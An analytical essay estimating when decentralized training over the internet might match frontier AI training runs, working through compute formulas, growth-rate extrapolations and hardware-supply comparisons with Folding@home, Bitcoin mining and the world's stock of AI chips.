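# When could AI training over the internet match frontier training runs?

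## What is being compared, and what it would mean to match

Companies that build the largest AI models usually train each one in a single data centre, or across a few that they control. In pooled training, which many sources call decentralized training, several owners contribute machines that train one model together by exchanging updates over the ordinary internet. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have trained language models with billions of parameters this way. They hope that many small contributors can assemble more computing power than any one contributor could afford alone.

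So far their runs are small. The most widely cited comparison is *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computation behind AI models. It estimated that the largest pooled runs were about a thousandth of the size of the largest runs of the day but were growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier runs. What a forecast based on those numbers means depends on what is being measured and what would count as catching up.

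### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. (Hardware speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second.) For language models a simple rule gives a good approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments from which the model learns). The 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. Running a token forward through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, or another 4 FLOP.

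For example, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on machines spread over several continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6e22 FLOP (a 6 followed by 22 zeros).

Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these models N in the rule counts only the active parameters. The rule describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training by reinforcement learning adds compute that the rule leaves out, because the model has to generate the answers it learns from.

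When a developer keeps N and D secret, we can estimate the same total by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the share of that maximum speed that goes into useful work. A common assumption for utilisation is 30%.

### Why training normally needs one cluster

A big run uses thousands of chips. The simplest way to divide the work is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model, called a replica, and a different slice of the data. Each replica computes an adjustment to the parameters, called a gradient. The replicas then average their gradients, apply the result and move on to the next slice. This averaging requires a lot of communication, because the replicas must exchange gradients at every step, and each gradient is as large as the model, with one number for every parameter.

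Epoch AI calculated how long this would take over a home connection, using the published details of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its training took about 235,000 steps. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange at full precision would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years. Inside a data centre, specialised cables and switches reduce the exchange to a small part of each step. Pooled training is possible only because newer methods let replicas train separately for long periods and compress what they send.

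### Pooled training and multi-site training

A training run can be spread over several places without being pooled. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complained that policy discussions often conflate two arrangements. In one, a single company coordinates a run across its own distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In the other, a community contributes the hardware, as with INTELLECT-1. The paper proposed "distributed" for the first and "decentralised" for the second, but usage has not settled, and Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both. "Multi-site" for the first and "pooled" for the second are harder to confuse.

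The distinction matters most with Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which describes a training run spread across many sites and concludes that it is technically feasible. Few places in the United States could supply 10 gigawatts to one campus, so the design places data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips, which could perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation. That is about 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, whose training run was then the largest known, according to Epoch AI.

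Most of the analysis concerns the time per exchange. Epoch AI imagines a model with 4 trillion active parameters (72 trillion in all) learning from 2,000 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6ND puts the training compute at 4.8e28 FLOP, which agrees with the hardware figure. The replicas can process about 1.1 billion tokens between exchanges before larger batches stop helping, so the run takes 1.8 million steps. To finish on time, each step can take just under five seconds. Keeping the delay below 5 per cent means completing every exchange within a quarter of a second. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to cover the fibre, which leaves most of that time for moving the data. This still requires a link of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, some 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

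The fibre and switches for such a network would cost about $410 million. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres would cost $90 billion and the servers $150 billion.

We can't infer much from this about volunteers. A 6-petabit link is 100 million times faster than the home connection in the DeepSeek example, and even a 10-gigabit business line could send the gradients of only a 560-million-parameter model in about a second. The design also assumes a single owner with identical chips that stay switched on, while a pooled run has to handle mixed hardware, peers that come and go, and strangers who may send bad data. Most importantly, it assumes that a company already has about $240 billion of buildings and servers and is deciding where to put them, whereas the main difficulty for a pooled project is getting the hardware. If anything, multi-site training makes the frontier harder to catch, because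 it removes one of the limits on the size of a company's own runs.

### Where the frontier is

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that frontier training compute had grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 4 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI fits this trend to language models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out, which is how it defines frontier models. An earlier Epoch AI study of the limits to scaling used a growth rate of 4 times a year.

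The difference between these rates compounds. Over five years, growth of 4 times a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, and growth of 6 times a year multiplies it by nearly 7,800. The interval also describes past growth, which may not continue at the same rate. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that compute growth may slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

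The largest known training run is hard to pin down. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still named Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post drawing on a New York Times analysis, gives a newer figure about twice as high for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month: nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 1e27.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check that with C = 6ND, because the company has not disclosed the model's size, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis notes. The hardware allows a rough check. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, as in the 10-gigawatt design. At the speed per chip assumed in that design and 30 per cent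 utilisation, 100,000 of them would need about ten weeks to reach 1e27 FLOP. Meta spent 72 days training Llama 3.1 405B, so the figure is at least plausible.

The newspaper's figure for Astra doesn't fit the trend well, though. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, fourteen months before Astra, and at 5 times a year the frontier should have grown more than sixfold in that time, but the largest known run only doubled in size. Growth may have slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that earlier GPT generations each grew roughly a hundredfold, and that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP to keep pace. If the newspaper's figure is right, OpenAI reached that level one generation late. But it is just as possible that some laboratory has done a larger run without disclosing its size, or that one of the two estimates is badly off.

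Epoch AI's estimates of training compute have wide margins of error. It labels a record "Confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30, in either direction. When developers disclose little, Epoch AI relies on indirect evidence. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* lists this evidence as hardware and training time, the cost of the run, or the model's benchmark scores. Estimates based on benchmark scores are a problem here because they infer compute from capability, so they cannot be used to show how the two are related.

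These errors matter less for a forecast of dates than their size suggests. With the frontier growing fivefold each year, a factor of 3 amounts to about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 to about a year and a half, and a factor of 30 to just over two years. Uncertainty about the frontier therefore makes the date of any match uncertain by a year or two, but it doesn't determine whether a match will happen.

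### Three ways to match

People who ask when pooled training will "match" frontier training can have quite different events in mind.

The most demanding standard is to match the compute of frontier runs at the same date, which keeps growing. Epoch AI's extrapolation uses this standard when it compares the growth rates of decentralized and frontier training compute. In its study of scaling limits, Epoch AI judged that runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the first limiting constraint. A pooled run on that scale would need about 3 million times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

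A much easier goal is to match the training compute of a past frontier model, which is fixed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP, roughly 330 times as much as INTELLECT-1. Reaching that level would not make a pooled project a rival to the leading laboratories. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of the time could carry out more than 20 such runs every month. Matching GPT-4's compute could still matter a great deal for the law, because compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties, are also fixed.

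Matching could also mean equal capability, which is what users care about and what the start-ups often promise. Kryś and colleagues report that the field's goal was to train models at the level of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by the end of 2025. That goal implies no particular amount of compute, because a more capable model doesn't always need more of it. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, focusing instead on post-training a smaller model, and still had the best model available when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Better methods can let a pooled run match an older model with less compute, but pooled training also gets somewhat less out of each FLOP than training in a data centre does.

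These meanings are easy to confuse in a forecast. Current estimates already put the frontier at 50 times GPT-4's scale, and the gap grows every year, so a forecast that pooled training could reach GPT-4's scale does not imply that pooled training could catch the frontier.

### The disagreement

Under the strictest meaning of "match", extrapolating Epoch AI's two growth rates from the end of 2025 has training over the internet catching up with frontier runs around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI does not expect progress to be that smooth, and doubts in the same article that pooled projects will gather frontier amounts of hardware this decade, however well the software works. That doubt is compatible with the 2031 date, which falls in the next decade. The dispute is over whether growth of 20 times a year can last long enough for the extrapolation to be meaningful.

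Others think regulators should not wait for the answer. Kryś and colleagues expect the big companies to stay ahead, but warn that the methods behind pooled training make it easier to avoid notice by splitting a run among several cloud providers. Epoch AI adds that if enforcement relies on training happening in large data centres, pooled projects limit which models regulators can reach. Both problems could arise while pooled runs are still far smaller than frontier runs.

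## The case that pooled training catches up around 2031

The forecast assumes that training compute keeps growing 20-fold a year for pooled runs and 5-fold a year for frontier runs. In its article of 29 December 2025, Epoch AI based the rate for pooled runs on a 600,000-fold rise in the compute of pooled projects since 2020. If both trends held, pooled runs would match frontier runs in size in five and a half years.

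The article's author does not expect both trends to hold, mainly because of the hardware required. In *Import AI 439*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) asked whether a pooled run could ever rival a frontier run and answered "Probably not". This goes further than Epoch AI, whose doubt extends only to 2030. Some builders of pooled networks, and their investors, are much more optimistic.

### How the growth rates give a date

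Suppose that frontier runs are now G times as large as pooled runs. Pooled runs grow by a factor p each year and frontier runs by a factor f, so the gap shrinks by a factor of p/f each year. With Epoch AI's rates that factor is 20/5, or 4. The two meet after t years, when (p/f) multiplied by itself t times equals G. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

t = ln(G) / ln(p/f)

For a gap of 1,000, this is 6.91 divided by 1.39, or 5.0 years. Epoch AI's answer of five and a half years implies a gap of about 2,000, because 4 to the power of 5.5 is 2,048. Both gaps fit its data. Epoch AI put the largest pooled runs between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, and Grok 4 at about 5e26, so the gap could be anywhere from about 830 to 8,300.

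Changing the inputs can move the date by years:

| Assumption | Gap now | Pooled growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rounded figures | 1,000 | 20× | 5× | 5.0 |
| Gap implied by "five and a half years" | 2,000 | 20× | 5× | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 compared with INTELLECT-1 | 8,300 | 20× | 5× | 6.5 |
| Slower frontier growth | 1,000 | 20× | 4× | 4.3 |
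| Faster frontier growth | 1,000 | 20× | 6× | 5.7 |
| 600,000-fold rise took five years | 1,000 | 14× | 5× | 6.7 |
| 600,000-fold rise took six years | 1,000 | 9× | 5× | 11.8 |
| Pooled growth falls to the frontier's rate | 1,000 | 5× | 5× | Never |

The catch-up date depends only slightly on the size of the gap. At these rates the gap shrinks fourfold every year, so making it eight times larger adds only a year and a half. The date depends much more on the growth rate of pooled runs, which is the least certain of the three inputs.

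A 600,000-fold rise over five years is about 14-fold a year, not 20-fold. A 20-fold yearly rate would mean the rise took about four years and five months. That would fit a first run in mid-2020 and a last one at the end of 2024, around when Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1. But the article came out a year after that, and its "since 2020" could cover up to six years, which would lower the rate to 9-fold a year and delay the catch-up date to 2037. Epoch AI may instead have fitted a line through all the runs, in which case the rate needn't match the one calculated from the first and last runs.

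The frontier's growth could slow after 2027, according to Epoch AI, once training runs reach about nine months and extending them further makes little economic sense. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI suggests that the top laboratories' compute could become tied to total chip production within a few years, once they use a much larger share of the world's chips. It estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. If the frontier grew at that rate and pooled training still grew 20 times a year, pooled training would catch up sooner, in 3.3 years.

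Slowing down only one side in the formula would be unfair, though, because pooled projects use chips from the same factories. A shortage severe enough to hold back the richest buyers would probably hold back pooled projects too.

The formula also doesn't show how large the training runs would become. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year for five and a half years from Grok 4's level, it reaches about 3.5e30 FLOP, 17 times the largest run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. Pooled runs would have to grow about 14-million-fold to reach that level, and they have grown 600,000-fold in their history so far.

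Starting from a 1,000-fold gap, the difference in FLOP between frontier and pooled training runs would keep widening for the first four and a half years and close only in the last six months. Someone tracking the sizes of the runs rather than their ratio would see almost no sign of a catch-up until it was nearly complete.

### Why the builders expect growth to continue

The most confident advocates have a financial interest in pooled training. Alexander Long founded Pluralis Research, and Nous Research develops a training network called Psyche. Jake Brukhman runs the investment firm CoinFund. According to *Our Investment in Pluralis*, by Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma, CoinFund funded Pluralis in 2024 and then co-led its next round with Union Square Ventures.

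In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) argued that there is "no core technical blocker" to pooled training. Long put internet links at about 200 megabits per second, compared with 500 gigabits per second inside a data centre, and proposed dealing with the slow links partly by splitting the model across machines. Each machine holds a few of the model's layers, runs the data through them and passes the intermediate results to the machine with the next layers. Gradients travel back along the same route.

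This arrangement becomes more practical as models grow. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles the data each machine has to send but quadruples the arithmetic it does between transfers, so slow links delay training less for a large model than for a small one. Long cited a 1.3-billion-parameter model that researchers had trained over 200-megabit links in about twice the usual time.

Dividing the model also lets machines contribute when they don't have enough memory for all of it. A single layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on a consumer graphics card. If a layer is too big for one machine, several can share its work.

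Epoch AI mostly agrees with Long about the technology. It calculates how much further the methods behind INTELLECT-1 could go. The peers in that run trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, using 8 bits per number. Using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the numbers would let the same links support a model 8 times as large. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model, so the compute would rise 64-fold. Exchanging updates while training continues could double the model's size again, which would quadruple the compute.

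Together, these improvements would increase a run's compute from INTELLECT-1's 6e22 FLOP to about 1.5e25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's. This supports Long's claim well at GPT-4's scale, but less well at the scale the frontier would reach by 2031, which is over 200,000 times larger. Epoch AI is optimistic that other methods could increase the compute of pooled training further, but notes that developers have not yet tried many of them at scale or in combination.

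Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that the largest companies keep building giant data centres, even though they struggle to find enough electricity for them, which suggests that spreading out a run has real disadvantages. Long accepts that pooled training might cost more, but replies that price matters less than quality, because users switch to the best model and the extra cost is then spread over more of them. So if pooled networks can gather more computing power than any company, they will train the best models despite the inefficiency.

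That argument depends on the size of the pool. Long concedes that volunteers alone have never come close to supplying enough computing power. At their peak, they provided about a hundredth of what Meta planned to buy in 2024. Long hopes that paying people will attract far more. Bitcoin pays people to run machines that secure its network, and in 2022 those machines drew about 17 gigawatts on average, some 70 times the power needed for Meta's planned chips. The comparison is in watts because Bitcoin machines do no floating-point arithmetic, which also means they can't train a model. Bitcoin therefore shows that payment can attract a lot of equipment, but not that equipment suitable for training is available to pool.

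Nous Research puts more weight on existing hardware. Its *Democratizing AI* describes enormous amounts of computing power sitting idle around the world, with more every day. Psyche divides a run into blocks of, for example, 500 training steps. Owners of spare chips can join or leave between blocks, so they can withdraw their chips at short notice when better-paid work comes along. Nous Research expects this flexibility to make training cheaper. It also expects communication to become less of a problem as models grow, because its compressed updates grow more slowly than the models.

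The difficulty of detecting bad updates could limit how far such a network can open to outside contributors. A contributor might send bad updates deliberately or by accident, and Psyche has to distinguish them from the small differences that honest contributors' machines produce. Nous Research has a theoretical method for checking, but calls a practical version an open problem. Checks that are too strict reject honest work, while checks that are too loose let an attacker gradually influence the model. A network that grows by admitting thousands of strangers can't rely on trust, even partly, the way a network of known partners can.

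The builders also have a political motive. Nous Research objects that when only large corporations can afford to train advanced models, those corporations decide what values the models have. Gensyn, another start-up, warns that if models keep getting larger, only laboratories with massive budgets will be able to do competitive research. Fortune (2025) reported the same concern about concentrated power among cryptocurrency founders. This motive is not evidence that pooled training will grow, but it may help explain why people contribute money and machines to projects that are so far behind.

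Brukhman makes the boldest forecast in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026), which presents pooled training as a third competitor in the AI race alongside the United States and China. Brukhman argues that critics first called pooled training impossible, then too expensive, then impossible to scale, and that each objection failed. In Brukhman's view, the gap will close and only the timing is uncertain. Brukhman compares the large laboratories to IBM, which wrongly believed, before the personal computer, that serious computing required a mainframe.

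The IBM comparison doesn't quite fit. Personal computers succeeded because they were good enough for many jobs on their own. They didn't have to be combined to match the largest mainframe, as computers in pooled training would have to be to match the frontier. The comparison works better for another of Brukhman's predictions, that communities will train specialised models for fields such as biology and mathematics, because those models could be valuable without frontier amounts of compute.

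Brukhman also interprets Epoch AI's figures as showing that pooled training is closing the gap at roughly four times the rate at which data centres are scaling. But four is the factor by which the ratio between the two shrinks each year. If pooled training does grow 20-fold a year, it doubles about every 2.8 months, while the frontier doubles every 5.2 months. By that measure, pooled training is growing a little less than twice as fast.

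### Growth from a tiny base

The 600,000-fold rise is due as much to how small the early runs were as to how large the recent ones are. The largest pooled runs used 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP, and dividing by 600,000 gives a starting point of only 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP. Templar, the largest active pooled network that Epoch AI found in 2025, could do that much computation in about a second. By the formula C = 6ND, 1e17 FLOP is roughly enough to train a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens.

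A run of that size is a laboratory experiment meant to show that a method works, so researchers at that stage had little reason to make it bigger than necessary. The later runs come from funded companies that advertise the size of their runs. Some of the growth since 2020 therefore reflects a one-time change in what people were trying to do.

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 run in which volunteers used consumer hardware to finish in 22 days what would have taken a standard machine with eight Nvidia V100 chips more than three months. A V100 can perform at most about 1.25e14 FLOP per second, so at 30 per cent utilisation, eight of them would perform about 2e21 FLOP in three months. Going from there to 6e23 FLOP at the end of 2025 is a 300-fold rise, or about 3.6 times a year, which is slower than growth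 at the frontier.

This estimate is crude, and the eight-chip machine may have run much less efficiently than it assumes. But even if the true figure was a tenth as large, growth since 2021 would be only about 6 times a year, and a 1,000-fold gap would take nearly 40 years to close. Neither date deserves much confidence, because the trend gives 2031 when it starts from one early run and the 2060s when it starts from another a year later.

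The other end of the trend is also uncertain because it depends on a handful of projects. One of the largest runs on Epoch AI's list is Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters that Nous Research planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. The full run would have taken 4.8e24 FLOP, eight times the top of Epoch AI's range, so the range can include only part of it. If Nous Research had completed the run by the end of 2025, the gap would have been about 100-fold, and the formula would give 3.4 years instead of 5.

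Fast growth is also easier when the totals are small. In 2026 Covenant AI announced a 72-billion-parameter model that about 20 peers had trained with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, or about 160 chips in total (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*). Growing 20-fold in a year would take 3,200 chips, which one wealthy sponsor could provide. A second year at that rate would take 64,000, and a third nearly 1.3 million. Longer runs and faster chips would reduce those numbers, but eventually recruiting a few more partners won't be enough, and the supply of hardware will become the main constraint.

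The trend is more useful for forecasting one or two years ahead than five. If pooled runs are growing 20-fold a year, the largest should reach between 1.2e24 and 1.2e25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and pass GPT-4's 2e25 during 2027. To reach the frontier in 2031, they would then have to keep growing at the same rate for about four more years.

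## The case that too little hardware can be pooled

Epoch AI doubts that enough hardware can be pooled, based on comparisons with the largest volunteer computing project in history, the equipment used to mine Bitcoin and the world's total stock of AI chips.

By these comparisons, volunteers might support a run of about 2e25 FLOP, while an investment the size of Bitcoin's could support 3e27, six times the compute of Grok 4. So Epoch AI doubts that pools can gather enough chips before frontier runs get larger, not that enough chips existed in 2025 for a pooled run of frontier size.

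### What volunteers have supplied

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move for drug research. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, about 30,000 volunteers supplied roughly 1e17 FLOP per second, according to Guru3D's *Folding@home Passes 1.5 ExaFLOPS in compute performance*. Interest then surged, and in April 2020 the network reached 2.43e18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

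Epoch AI multiplies Folding@home's peak by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days and gets 2.1e25 FLOP, about what GPT-4 took. This assumes every machine does useful training work at full speed the whole time. In the same article, Epoch AI assumes only 30 per cent utilisation for a Microsoft data centre. At that rate, Folding@home would provide about 6e24 FLOP, just under a third of GPT-4's compute.

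Even the peak speed is probably too high for this purpose. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) explained that the project's total included every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days, so the machines were not necessarily all running at once. In the project forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!*, one user suggested that the headline unit counts about twice as many operations as the hardware performs. If so, the true peak was nearer 1.2e18 operations per second.

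Kryś and colleagues warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into training compute, because the two kinds of work are so different. A protein simulation splits into pieces that each machine can finish alone. The difference shows in the data traffic. Folding@home's director said about 6 terabytes of results arrived each hour at the peak, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*. Kryś and colleagues count about 280,000 graphics cards in the network, which works out to roughly 20 megabytes an hour per card. Each peer in the INTELLECT-1 run had to send about 10 gigabytes every 45 minutes, an hourly rate some 600 times as high.

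The network also included 4.8 million ordinary processors, but Kryś and colleagues calculate that the graphics cards did about 94 per cent of the work. Millions of laptops would therefore add very little computing power.

Pools of AI chips have already come close to the record speed of Folding@home, the most successful volunteer project ever. Epoch AI puts Templar, the network run by Covenant AI, at 9e17 FLOP per second, and Folding@home's peak was only 2.7 times as fast. Epoch AI describes Templar's figure as effective throughput, meaning useful work. If that is right, Templar was already doing more useful work than Folding@home could have done at 30 per cent utilisation. But the figure is also close to the maximum speed of the roughly 160 chips that Covenant AI used for its 72-billion-parameter model, so it may not account for utilisation at all. Either way, pooled training would not grow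 much by matching Folding@home's peak.

### Gaming cards

Graphics cards have become much faster since 2020, so a similar surge of volunteers would now supply more compute. Kryś and colleagues leave a precise estimate of this to future work. A rough one needs six assumptions:

- 100 million computers worldwide have a gaming card recent enough to help with training.
- One owner in a hundred joins, which gives a million cards, or 3.6 times as many as Folding@home had.
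- The average card performs 5e13 FLOP per second using 16 bits per number, about a twentieth of the speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip.
- Each card is available for eight hours a day.
- Utilisation is 30 per cent.
- The run lasts 100 days.

Multiplying these gives 4.3e25 FLOP, about twice GPT-4's compute. Only the number of volunteers has a precedent, and the other inputs are guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of two or more. The total falls to 1.2e25 FLOP with Folding@home's 280,000 cards instead of a million, and rises to 1.3e27 with ten million cards running day and night.

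The utilisation figure is probably the most optimistic assumption. Most gaming cards can't hold a large model, so the volunteers would have to split it between them, as Long proposed, and train it over home connections. On the other assumptions, reaching the 1e27 FLOP reported for GPT-6 Astra would take about 23 million cards, nearly a quarter of all those assumed to exist. Gaming cards might support a run of GPT-4's size, but a frontier run would need data-centre chips.

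### What Bitcoin's money would buy

Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's equipment at about $30 billion, using costs published by the mining company IREN. In late 2024, IREN put the cost of one exahash per second (a billion billion guesses at Bitcoin's puzzle each second) at $30 million, including the machines and the infrastructure to run them. The whole network was running at about 943 exahashes per second, so at that rate its equipment would cost about $28 billion.

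Epoch AI estimates that this much money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model using about 3e27 FLOP. But this compares only capital. By IREN's figures, nearly two thirds of the cost is for mining chips, which can't be used for training.

Bitcoin is also a less impressive precedent when measured in money than in electricity use, the measure Long compared. Under IREN's assumptions, $28 billion of mining equipment draws about 14 gigawatts, or $2 of equipment per watt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating data-centre costs uses about $30 per watt, so an AI network drawing as much power as Bitcoin would cost around 15 times as much to build.

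One company can now spend more on a single site than has been spent on the whole Bitcoin network. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest AI data centre, with as much computing power as 1.475 million H100 chips. Using 8-bit numbers at 30 per cent utilisation, it could perform about 7.6e27 FLOP in 100 days, two and a half times what Epoch AI expects from Bitcoin's $30 billion.

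Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups pooling hardware for training had raised a total of about $145 million in venture capital, half a per cent of the value of Bitcoin's equipment. The start-ups don't have to buy every chip themselves. Bitcoin's miners bought their own machines because the network paid them in a currency they could sell. A training network that pays in its own tokens also needs people to buy those tokens, and the buyers presumably have to believe that the finished model will earn money.

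### One per cent of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's broadest comparison is with all the AI chips in the world. In December 2025 it put the stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is enough hardware to match the speed of one H100. Epoch suggests that a significant fraction could be idle for long periods, but doesn't estimate how much of it a pool could get.

Suppose a pool got 1 per cent, or 157,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP per second at 16 bits per number, so at 30 per cent utilisation:

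157,000 × 1e15 × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds = 4e26 FLOP

That is close to Grok 4's 5e26. Training at 8 bits, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs use, would double the speed and give 8e26. The lower figure is safer for a pool with many older chips. The 1 per cent is only an illustration. A pool that size would be far larger than any yet assembled. It would need about 1,000 times as many chips as Covenant AI used, or fewer if they were newer and faster.

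The stock has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably operating. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. One per cent of that could perform 1.3e27 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than the figure reported for Astra.

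This estimate probably overstates the usable supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery, even if nobody has installed them, and doesn't subtract retired ones. It also adds up chips of very different designs, including those Google makes for itself. If 12 to 16 million chips were operating at the end of 2025, the same growth gives 31 to 42 million a year later, and 1 per cent of those could perform between 8e26 and 1.1e27 FLOP.

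So 1 per cent of the stock has been enough for roughly one frontier run in both years. That makes hardware look less scarce than the Folding@home comparison does, but most of it belongs to companies with little reason to join a pool. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If none of them took part, a pool would need about one in 29 of the remaining chips to reach 1 per cent of the total.

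The leading AI developers, some of which rent from those owners, were probably using no more than half of the operating stock. The central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI in December 2025. But much of the rest was running open models, recommending posts and advertisements, or generating images and video, and a pool's organizers would have to outbid those users.

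### How long the growth could last

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that pooled networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. It says that with longer runs, they could train models using 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as in 2025, so the fast growth could last 3 to 6 years.

Those numbers are inconsistent. At 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold rise takes ln(50) / ln(20), or 1.3 years, and a 5,000-fold rise takes 2.8 years. Counting from the end of 2025, growth would reach these limits between spring 2027 and late 2028. Growth could last 3 to 6 years only if it were about 4-fold a year.

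Epoch AI may have used the rate at which pooled runs gain on the frontier, which is fourfold a year because pooled runs grow 20-fold and the frontier fivefold. That rate would be correct if the hardware available to pools also grew fivefold a year. But if it grew 2.6-fold, like the world's computing capacity, pooled runs would reach the rising limits in 1.9 to 4.2 years.

The table shows how long the largest pooled runs would take to reach each fixed limit if they grew 20-fold a year from 6e23 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for such runs in 2025.

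| Hardware used for 100 days | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase from 6e23 | Years at 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home's peak, 30% utilisation | 6e24 | 10× | 0.8 |
| Folding@home's peak, full utilisation | 2.1e25 | 35× | 1.2 |
| One million gaming cards, eight hours a day | 4.3e25 | 72× | 1.4 |
| 1% of the late-2025 chip stock | 4e26 | 670× | 2.2 |
| 1% of the estimated stock at the end of 2026 | 1.3e27 | 2,100× | 2.6 |
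| AI data centre costing as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3e27 | 5,000× | 2.8 |

Longer runs wouldn't delay the limits by much. Training for 300 days instead of 100 would triple the compute, but at this growth rate, compute triples in less than five months.

The range for the size of the networks also looks too high. If Folding@home's peak is a 30-fold expansion, the starting point is about 8e16 FLOP per second, less than a tenth of the speed Epoch AI gives for Templar. Starting from Templar's speed, the networks could grow between 2.7-fold and about 330-fold.

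These corrections strengthen Epoch AI's main conclusion, because pooled training would run short of hardware well before 2031. Even if pooled runs reached 3e27 FLOP in late 2028, the largest frontier runs would still be about 16 times larger, assuming they had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level.

After that, pooled runs could grow only as fast as their supply of chips. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic have a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year, while the total triples. Within five years they would have about 80 per cent, and the compute left for everyone else would grow only a little more than twofold a year. A pool that had already recruited all the willing owners would then fall further behind, unless the chip shortage slowed frontier runs just as much.

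### Why chip owners keep their chips together

Anyone with thousands of chips usually gets more out of them by putting them in one building, because training over the internet loses efficiency with each added peer. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid it for this reason, since they can afford to build efficient data centres. Pooling mainly appeals to people who can't gather enough chips any other way, and these people tend to have the fewest chips to contribute.

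Paying for chips doesn't solve the problem. Media reports cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on cloud computing at $16 billion in 2025, a year in which its capacity grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent per year. At this price, renting 157,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost about $650 million, over four times what the start-ups had raised. A project with that much money could rent a single cluster and train its model there. Pooling is worth the trouble only if contributors charge much less than the market price, or if the project values independence from any one provider.

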